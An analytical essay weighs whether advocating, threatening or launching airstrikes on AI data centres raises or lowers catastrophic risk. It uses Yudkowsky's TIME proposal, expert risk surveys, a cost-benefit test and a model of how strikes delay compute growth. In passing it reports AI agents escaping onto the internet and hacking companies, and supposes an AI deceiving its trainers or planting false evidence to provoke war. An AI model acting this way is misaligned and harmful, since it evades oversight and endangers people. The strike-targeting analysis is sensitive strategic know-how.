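# Would calling for extreme measures against AI, such as airstrikes on data centres, raise or lower catastrophic risk?

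## What has been proposed, and the three questions it raises

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An open letter published the same day asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted a halt, meaning an agreed worldwide stop to the training of more capable AI, with no end date. He also wanted governments to enforce it, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres of countries that kept training. Supporters regard this as an unavoidable part of any rule backed by force. Critics answer that the bombing, the threat of it, or even the recommendation could itself cause a disaster.

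They disagree about catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Extinction is the extreme case, but a nuclear war between great powers could also qualify, so any estimate of this risk has to include the dangers of the proposed measures as well as the dangers of AI.

### The passage in TIME

Yudkowsky first proposed that governments shut down every large training run and every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, the specialised chips used to train and run AI). They would cap the compute (processing power) that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms achieved the same result with less. They would also track every GPU sold. Governments and armed forces would not be exempt. He said he might exempt systems built only for problems in biology, but would drop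 that exemption if it complicated matters at all.

His plan did not require every country to agree. Two days later, he wrote that it would be impossible if they all had to sign voluntarily. A coalition that included nuclear powers could begin, and it would hold countries outside it to the same rule. In the sentence that made the article notorious, he wrote that if intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

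Under this scheme, building a cluster could trigger a strike well before anyone has trained anything dangerous on it, even in a country that never signed the agreement. Most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike an outsider. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

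A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak but rejected the comparison with bombing data centres. The commenter wrote that states have sometimes used force against nuclear programmes, but have never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspect of having a reactor, and that such a treaty would be incendiary. The objection seems fair, because Israel's raid targeted one building, whereas a standing rule would apply to every country, including those able to retaliate.

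### What he did and did not mean

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing a nuclear attack. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop their research. In an addendum of 31 March he denied this, saying he meant a conventional attack on the data centre, even if the country that owns it has nuclear weapons and vows to use them in reply. He was willing to risk the other side using nuclear weapons first, but he saw no reason to give up the taboo on first use. The text of his article supports this reading.

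Yudkowsky's clarification refutes the charge that he wanted countries threatened with nuclear attack. VICE's headline is still largely accurate, since his article does rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange. The same critic argued that an American airstrike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one on a data centre in San Antonio, would start a war, "full stop". That is too strong for a forecast, but the clarification doesn't resolve the worry behind it, since Yudkowsky explicitly accepted that a nuclear power might retaliate.

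Yudkowsky spelled all this out to prevent a war that starts because one side misjudges what the other will do, a concern largely separate from the merits of the halt. Suppose the governments of Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone. Russia, outside their agreement, starts to build a large cluster and promises a nuclear reply to any attack on it. If the three governments really believe the danger, they will bomb the cluster anyway, because they think the alternative is worse. But Russia may expect them to back down, since a nuclear threat usually makes others back down. It goes on building, they attack, and it carries out its promise. Had Russia known what they would do, it might never have started building. Yudkowsky wrote that both world wars began from this kind of lack of clarity, though most histories of either war give a more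 complicated account.

Governments that believed firmly enough in the danger of AI would launch the same strikes even if they were mistaken, so the argument does not depend on the fear being correct. Its weaker assumption is that others would believe the announcement. Russia might hear the warning and still count on fear of nuclear war to stop the attack. The three governments would then have to choose between a strike that could start such a war and a retreat that would lead everyone to ignore their next warning.

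Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the proposal. He called it a last resort that humanity probably does not have, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### Why data centres, and why the fear

Compute is easier to bomb than most of what goes into an AI system, since researchers can move abroad and anyone can copy a program onto a drive. Training a leading model takes a very large number of scarce, expensive chips working together for weeks or months. Companies therefore put them in huge buildings with heavy cooling equipment and large power lines, which satellites can photograph. The chips also come from few factories, so governments have some hope of counting them. This means inspectors could check whether a rule about compute was being followed, and an air force could enforce it by striking data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of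 AGI* mentions that Iranian missiles have hit data centres of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. That case suggests that such buildings may also serve customers who have nothing to do with training advanced AI.

The proposal stems from fear of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the step before it, AI that merely matches people.) Developers train such systems rather than writing their aims line by line, and training produces an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read well. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence made this way would not care about human beings and would win any contest with them, and that the first failure would kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. He calls this the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. Others take the danger seriously with less certainty. The Washington Free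 Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a nuclear weapon remains a tool under someone's control, while a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. Doubters dispute different parts of the case. The VICE article called the models of 2023 mindless "stochastic parrots" and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which exist. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged humility in December 2025 because nobody knows whether AGI is possible at all. The same month, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the book-length version of Yudkowsky's argument and found its foundations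 open to dispute. Of these objections, the parrot one has held up worst. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet that spring and by July were hacking other companies. Those events make it hard to maintain that AI systems only echo text, but they fall far short of showing that a later system would want to kill everyone, or could.

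### Three uses of force

People who argue about bombing data centres often have different attacks in mind. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold a halt that binds everyone, including the enforcers. If the United States went first, it would need to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. Researchers at MIRI have since drafted an agreement along these lines. Yudkowsky's later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, summarises the idea as putting all the expensive chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He acknowledged that such a treaty would need force, but wrote that the force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that a government that follows the rule knows in advance that nobody will bomb it.

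A government might also attack to stop a rival from getting ahead while continuing its own programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, considers such a rivalry and recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. A March 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for the same kind of rivalry. Under MAIM, rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each expects the others to sabotage it. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* cites the strategy paper as a warning that a bid for monopoly would provoke attacks on data centres.

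A TechRadar writer asked whether anyone who would bomb a rival's AGI project would also accept that China could be justified in bombing American data centres. Someone enforcing a common halt can say yes, if the Americans break it, but someone trying to win the race can't. To the government being attacked, though, the two kinds of attack look much alike, because it may have no good way to check that the attacker has closed its own clusters. This is why it matters so much to Yudkowsky's scheme that armed forces get no exemption. If the enforcers kept one military programme going, their enforcement would be hard to tell from a bid for dominance.

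Violence by private persons is a separate matter. Early on 10 April 2026, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, a Texan aged 20 allegedly attacked Sam Altman's house in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Three days before the alleged attack, somebody had reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman, after the approval of a data centre in his district, and left a note against data centres at his door. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, described both incidents and how quickly the established campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home.

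In an addendum dated 30 March 2023, Yudkowsky had already used an example much like the Indianapolis case to explain what he was not calling for. He wrote that planning rules, like all laws, are ultimately backed by force, and that he thought some of those rules were wrong but still did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He distinguished lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, from unlawful force, but did not claim that everything lawful is good.

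Not everyone thinks this distinction clears Yudkowsky. Days after the attack on Altman's home, the AI engineer John Alioto argued on Liron Shapira's interview show that the TIME article was violent rhetoric and had contributed to the situation. In the episode, *Was Yudkowsky's "Destroy A Rogue Data Center" Comment a Call For Violence?*, Shapira replied that any strictly enforced treaty ultimately relies on force, which would be used only against those who break the treaty. Alioto objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position. He was at least partly right, because the article also covers countries that never joined. But an attack on their data centres would still be carried out by a state, and nothing in the article invites readers to burn down a house. Whether some reader might take it that way is a question about the article's effects, which can't be settled by analysing its wording.

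### The call, the threat and the strike

The question of whether extreme measures raise or lower catastrophic risk covers three separate acts. A call is public advocacy of such measures by people who have no power to order them, as in the TIME article. A threat is a government's readiness to use force against an AI project, either declared or understood by others. A strike is a physical attack on data centres, chip factories or their power supply. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage do not count as strikes here, though governments may threaten those too. Each act needs its own comparison with a world in which nobody does it.

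Threatening force and then not having to use it has a very different effect on the risk from using it. Yudkowsky himself played down this distinction, writing that the two are not very different morally, and he may be right about that.

Suppose a coalition announces that it will bomb any large training cluster built outside the halt. If a government planning such a cluster believes the threat and cancels, the threat has lowered the risk from AI without a strike, which might have started a war. If the government thinks the coalition is bluffing and builds the cluster anyway, the coalition must attack or back down, and the threat has made war more likely. Someone can therefore think a strike would be a calamity and still favour the threat, provided they also think the other side will believe it. An attack without warning gives up the chance that a warning alone would have stopped the cluster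 from being built.

A call for extreme measures can have political effects even when no government has made a threat. The CNAS report of August 2026 came from a think tank. Its lead author, a former official, had listed missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, and TechRadar reported this under a headline that said he was urging Washington to bomb Chinese data centres. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that these ideas could later become official policy. This gave newspaper readers in China a new reason to distrust the United States, though no American government had threatened anything.

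Some people would keep the threat of force but not call for it publicly. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have advised the American government on AI risk, want the United States to prepare enforcement tools for a future deal with China. Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, asked them whether those tools should include bombs, in case some data centres go rogue. Jeremie Harris said that here they differed from Yudkowsky: "Certain things don't have to be said." The two positions are not quite opposites, even if this sounds like the vagueness Yudkowsky warned against. Yudkowsky's case for clarity is about governments. A joint declaration from London, Washington and Beijing would give Moscow real information about what those governments will do, while a magazine article can tell it only what the author would like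 them to do.

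## Accepting some risk of war to lower the risk of extinction

Yudkowsky knew that his proposal had a price, and he invited people to argue about it. In the posts gathered in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he wrote that he had been frank about the force behind his treaty partly to help honest opponents argue that it was not worth its cost. The argument for paying the price goes like this:

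1. Superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone.
2. A worldwide halt would make that less likely.
3. A halt with no force behind it would fail.
4. A nuclear war would leave survivors.
5. So governments should accept some added risk of nuclear war to make the halt hold.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises without estimates of how large the risks are. All four could be true, and the policy would still be a disaster if a halt lowered the danger from AI only slightly and enforcing it made nuclear war likely. The dependence on estimates can also help the argument's supporters, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in five would reject the word "probably" in the first premise but might still accept the conclusion.

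The case for using force depends heavily on the claim that a halt would fail without it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), holds that stopping the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If so, a single holdout could undo the halt. But a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options. It could spend billions or even trillions on making AI safe, and it could sanction a holdout or cut off its chip supply. Only what bombing adds to these measures can count in its favour, and it would add little if they worked nearly as well.

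### The test and a worked example

Let *q* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if governments do not adopt the policy, and *r* the share of that chance which the policy removes. Let *w* be the chance of nuclear war that the policy adds, and *s* the badness of a nuclear war relative to an AI catastrophe, so that *s* = 1 means the two are equally bad. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its badness. The policy lowers the total expected loss only if

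*q* × *r* > *w* × *s*

A threat leads to nuclear war through several steps, so it helps to break *w* up:

*w* = chance that a country defies the halt × chance of a strike if it does × chance of nuclear war if there is a strike

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the chance of defiance is one in two, the chance of a strike after defiance is one in two, and the chance of nuclear war after a strike is one in five. Then *w* is 5%. Suppose also that the policy removes a quarter of the AI risk. Someone who counts deaths might set *s* at 0.6, assuming that a nuclear war would kill about 60% of humanity and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might set it at 0.05, because survivors of a nuclear war could still have descendants.

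| *q* | *r* | *w* | *s* | Gain (*q* × *r*) | Cost (*w* × *s*) | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.6 | 5 points | 3 points | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.25 points | 3 points | No |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.05 | 5 points | 0.25 points | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 0.05 | 1.25 points | 0.25 points | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.6 | 1 point | 3 points | No |

All the inputs in the table are invented. A harm of 3 points is as bad as adding 3 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe. With *r* at 25%, *w* at 5% and *s* at 0.6, the policy breaks even when *q* is 12%. If *s* is 0.05 instead, it breaks even when *q* is 1%. The last row could describe a world where sanctions and chip controls would already have removed most of the risk that a halt can remove, leaving only 5% for the bombs to remove.

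A policy that passes this test when governments announce it can fail when they have to carry it out. In the first row, once a country has defied the halt, the coalition has to decide whether to strike. A strike now carries a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, which someone who counts deaths would weigh as a loss of 12 points. With *q* still at 20%, the strike would have to remove more than 60% of the AI risk to be worth it. So a coalition that counts deaths should back down, and a rival that has done the same sum will expect it to. That makes the rival more likely to defy the halt, so the original figures no longer hold. The coalition can avoid this problem by binding itself in advance, by caring mostly about future generations, or by believing that the danger from AI is much greater than 20%, as the governments Yudkowsky imagines do.

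The test also leaves out the good that advanced AI would have done during the halt, such as curing diseases. Some people think AI could also protect humanity from other dangers, so delaying it would add some risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated that a one-year delay of superintelligence would lower AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, by only 0.0001%. If he means percentage points, three years of delay would roughly offset the 3 points of risk that the policy adds in the first row. His 1% is a judgement about what people would do with the extra time, which nobody can measure in advance.

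### Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, and a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers.

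Both medians are below the break-even point of 12%, but a minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised both means above it. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which supports the policy, while someone who suspects that the extreme answers are mostly noise will prefer the median, which doesn't. I don't think either choice is obviously wrong, and I find it uncomfortable that a case for risking nuclear war should depend on it.

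In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from its standing panel of AI experts using a lower threshold than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and at 2% if it progresses slowly. For rapid progress, the median was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. These forecasts support the policy less than they first seem to, because many of the catastrophes they cover would leave most people alive, and a nuclear war would be about as bad as those catastrophes, or worse.

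Individual estimates of the risk vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, and the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

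People who work on AI safety may know more about the danger than other researchers, but many chose the work because they already feared it. SMARTmania reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research, which published Irving's interview, acknowledged that it had found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, for example, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the researchers' survey lay between 40% and 60%. Asking language models instead does not solve this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models, the middle 90% of which lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers are much closer together than those of human experts, but the models learned from human writing, including the published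 polls, so the answers hardly count as 241 further opinions.

The test also needs *q*, the chance of catastrophe without the policy, but most of these people estimated the chance of catastrophe overall, and they may have expected governments to step in. A forecaster who gives 5% because she expects a strict treaty might give 30% for a world without one. Williams's figure is closer to what the test needs because it assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, though it is also one man's guess.

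### How likely and how bad a nuclear war would be

No survey estimates what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre. The closest informed estimate comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", a remark quoted in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The United States never bombed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, so one in five may be too low for a crisis that starts with bombing. Using one in three instead raises *w* to about 8% and the added risk in the first row of the table from 3 points to 5, which eliminates the policy's advantage. However, Kennedy may have overestimated the odds, and there was no nuclear war.

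The middle step, from defiance to a strike, is also hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might still risk war to avoid being dominated. In the test, reluctance to strike lowers *w*, but it also makes the threat less believable, which lowers *r* too.

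More is known about how bad a nuclear war would be. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. The researchers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The 0.6 in the example is roughly 5 billion deaths as a share of today's population of about 8 billion.

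Researchers dispute the soot assumptions. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and others replied that the team had modelled a fire with too little fuel. If the lower soot estimates are right and hold for larger wars, famine would kill far fewer people. If *s* were 0.2, for example, the policy in the first row would break even at a *q* of 4%, below every survey average given above.

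An AI catastrophe might also kill fewer people than Yudkowsky expects. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers why a takeover would kill people. AIs might kill large numbers to seize or keep power, or their industry might make the Earth unlivable as it expanded. Neither would necessarily kill everyone. If a takeover killed half of humanity on average, a nuclear war that killed 60% would kill more people. In that case *s* would be 1.2, and the policy in the first row would fail by 6 points to 5.

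Comparing war with extinction by the number of deaths is a value judgement. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends human history. People who agree with him will give *s* a very low value. Others think that nobody is wronged by never being born, so they will keep *s* near the share of living people killed.

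In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The hundredfold gap does not show whether accepting some risk of war passes the test, because his nuclear figure combines the chance that a war happens with the chance that it permanently ruins humanity's future. If the chance of a full nuclear war this century were 10%, another invented number, then about one such war in a hundred would do permanent damage on that scale, and *s* would be near 0.01 for someone who counts only the long-run future. Ord's figure is also for the century he expected, in which governments do not threaten to bomb each other's data centres, so although it can help to set *s*, it can't show that *w* is small.

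### Whether such estimates can justify risking a war

The commentator Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concluded from the December 2024 survey that the field cannot agree on anything. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in the 1960s wrongly forecast disaster from overpopulation.

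Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. They think even someone who considers the risk probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it. Ehrlich's failed forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. In response to Khlaaf's complaint, researchers can test some steps on the way to catastrophe, such as whether AI systems deceive the people who train them, but they cannot safely test the last step.

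These replies show that the danger deserves attention, but justifying a war would take a much stronger case. Rendall and colleagues themselves recommend joint safety research and avoiding a race. One reader answered Hanania that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. That is reasonable for cheap measures, such as funding more safety research, which would be worth the money at either figure. But disagreement among experts matters more when the policy itself is more dangerous. The reader's argument is wrong for the policy in the table, which yields a gain of half a point at 2% and more than 4 points at 17%, against a loss of 3.

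VICE's point that nuclear weapons already exist is a good reason to be more confident about *s* than about what a superintelligence would do. But a war over a data centre is as hypothetical as an AI takeover, and its probability is also a guess. The people at risk from AI are no less real, since many of them are alive now. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk is about 1% and compelling if it is above 50%. Somebody replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million. That is correct, but the same arithmetic applies to the risk of war. A 5% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people amounts to 250 million expected deaths, while a policy that removed a quarter of a 1% risk of extinction would save 20 million lives in expectation.

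The sum leaves out who does the killing, which matters to many people. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined Uganda building an AI to cure a disease that plagues the country. Foreign governments with which Uganda had signed no treaty would order it to stop, and bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even if those governments offered compensation. The test counts a death from a bomb the same as a death from a rogue AI, so anyone who believes that governments must not kill innocent people to prevent a greater harm will reject the policy whatever *q* is. Most people hold a weaker view, on which such killing can be justified, but only if the policy passes the test by a wide margin.

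A nuclear war might not end the danger from AI. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* expected a collapse of civilisation to last a few centuries, during which other threats to humanity's survival would remain. If survivors rebuilt industry, they could eventually build AI again, perhaps with less trust between countries than before. This has little effect on the sum, because even a war that ended AI risk permanently would remove a 20% risk only in the 5% of cases where the war occurs, a reduction of at most 1 percentage point. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that an AI trying to destroy humanity might start the war itself. It could provoke the coalition to attack by spreading false evidence of a cluster in a nuclear-armed country, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction helped start the Iraq war. A policy that makes the discovery of a data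 centre grounds for attack would give such an AI this opportunity, so *w* should include that risk.

The test gives alarming results when *q* is high. With Yudkowsky's 95%, *r* at 25% and *s* at 0.05, the gain is almost 24 points, and even a certain nuclear war would offset only 5 of them, so a policy guaranteed to start one would pass. Anyone sufficiently sure of any disaster could argue the same way, not only governments worried about AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts wrote that violence may be rational for someone who thinks doom is likely and a sudden leap in AI is imminent, though the commenter also thought that violence works less well than people suppose.

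Supporters have two answers. The first is that passing the test shows only that a policy is better than doing nothing. The policy must also be better than the alternatives, and a treaty that held with sanctions alone would be better than one that led to nuclear war. The second, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that people with unusual beliefs should be very cautious about acting on them, but Yudkowsky was making a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from experts with much lower estimates. Both answers help, but they rely on other options and other people's judgement, so supporters who give them concede that one person's high estimate of *q* is not enough. The answers also give little protection against a government that has come to share the estimate and believes it has no alternatives left.

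### Threatening a country that can retaliate

The most detailed criticism of the proposal from within the effective altruism movement concerns nuclear brinkmanship, the practice of pushing a crisis towards nuclear war in the hope that the other side gives way. The Effective Altruism Forum critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping saw AI as an imminent threat to humanity and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at below 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further ultimatums, from China and from others who saw that the method worked. They would be more likely to hide their data centres and speed up their AI research, in case AI could help defend against nuclear weapons. When the deadline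 came, China would have to back down or attack. The ultimatum would have raised the risk of war without lowering the risk from AI.

In the test, the critic's estimate makes defiance almost certain. If the other two steps keep their invented values, *w* doubles to about 10% and the expected harm is about 6 points for someone who counts deaths. The threat deters almost nobody, so the only benefit comes from the strikes. If they removed 5% of the AI risk, the benefit would be at most 5 points, and the policy would fail the test even if catastrophe were otherwise certain. Someone who cares mainly about future generations, and so sets *s* near zero, would put the harm at only half a point and could still favour the policy when *q* is above 10%. The critique is therefore much stronger against people who count deaths.

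Several people answered that the analogy is unfair, because Yudkowsky's halt would bind the enforcers too. A government that gave way would be accepting a rule the others already obeyed, so it would have less reason to expect endless new demands. Smaller countries might comply. The critic had foreseen this and replied that a nuclear-armed country that refused to join would recreate the original confrontation. That seems right, but a country is surely more likely to comply when Britain, the United States and China all make the same demand and have shut down their own clusters, though it is unclear how much more likely.

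Others thought the critic exaggerated the danger of escalation. One pointed out that every delivery of weapons to Ukraine had carried some risk of nuclear war, and that Russia had tolerated them despite its threats. Another mentioned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and its similar attack on Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and arming a country that is defending itself is very different from bombing a nuclear power's own territory. The examples make a strike on a weak state look less dangerous, but they are little help in judging the risk of a strike on Russia or China.

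A further reply was that the Chinese government isn't suicidal and would come to see the danger for itself. If so, it might join the halt without any threat, in which case the threat adds almost nothing to *r*. If it doesn't see the danger, it has strong reason to treat the threat as an attempt to hold China back, and to defy it. Threatening a nuclear power is therefore most useful when its leaders half believe in the danger and would like everyone to stop, but are tempted to cheat. Even a modest chance of losing a very expensive data centre might deter those leaders. If it doesn't, the value of the policy depends on how much delay the bombing would cause.

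## How much delay destroying data centres would buy

A country whose data centre is bombed still has its researchers and algorithms, and it can rebuild. Destroying compute would therefore only delay AI development. Whether that is worth a risk of war depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

### Why destroyed compute comes back

The AI industry adds chips so fast that today's stock soon becomes a small part of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and that an attack destroys 90% of it without interrupting the supply of new ones. The next year's deliveries would equal the whole of the old stock, so the country would be back to its old level in about eleven months. More distant goals slip by less. If a future system needs eight times the old stock, the country would have got there in three years without the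 attack, and now gets there less than two months late. In general,

delay in years = log(1 + *d*/*m*) ÷ log *g*

where *d* is the share of the stock that the attack destroys, *m* is the stock that the goal requires, as a multiple of the stock before the attack, and *g* is the factor by which the stock would have grown each year.

If the attack instead stops chip production for two years, and production then resumes where it left off, every goal that needs more chips than the country already has is delayed by two years. Goals for which it already has enough chips are not delayed.

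A country whose data centres are attacked can also concentrate its remaining chips in one project. Suppose its leading AI project had 20% of the national stock, with the rest spread among other companies. An attack destroys half of everyone's chips, and the government gives 90% of what is left to the leading project. That project now has 45% of the original stock, more than twice what it had before the attack. On these numbers, an attacker would have to destroy about 78% of the country's chips to leave the leading project with fewer than it had before. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will pool its chips in any case, so that at least one Chinese company can come close to the American ones. A country that has already pooled its chips would gain less from doing so after an attack.

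Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. If the number needed for a given result halves every year, a tenth of the chips that survived an attack could do the work of the original stock in a little over three years, without any new chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms and hardware, along with ways of training one system across many sites, will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. Airstrikes would then have no obvious target. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so destroying most of the chips would also slow progress in algorithms.

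Chips need buildings and electricity too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled the finances of data centres and found that how soon they get power matters more to their owners than energy prices or tax breaks. A year's delay would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Waiting for power would slow rebuilding, though a government at war could bypass the permits and queues that delay companies in peacetime.

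### A model of the delay

One researcher has combined these effects in a model of how much the United States and China could delay each other's AI development by destroying compute. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is processing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It sets the effective compute needed for certain milestones, including superintelligence, and calculates when each country would reach them with and without an attack.

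One of the main inputs is Romeo Dean's forecast of growth in the world's compute. Data from the research institute Epoch AI help to divide that compute between countries and between data centres. In the model, China has about 14% of the world total, falling to 9% by the time of an attack because the United States is assumed to have closed off some of China's supply. The link between compute and better software comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

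The researcher tried three sizes of attack:

| Size | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or chip production | Very little delay from hitting data centres; a peak delay nearly ten times as long from hitting chip production, but only early on |
| Medium | Both, in one campaign | A peak delay not much longer, but later attacks still work |
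| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

Overall, the researcher suggests that such attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Even these delays would require hitting several dozen targets, so it is hard to imagine a nuclear power treating the attack as limited.

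In the model, the victim's government can pool compute by giving 90% of all surviving and future compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for AI research. Pooling nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After some minimal attacks it more than cancels the delay, leaving the leading company with more compute than if nobody had attacked. The researcher gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that is meant to slow American AI but speeds it up by frightening Washington into pooling American chips.

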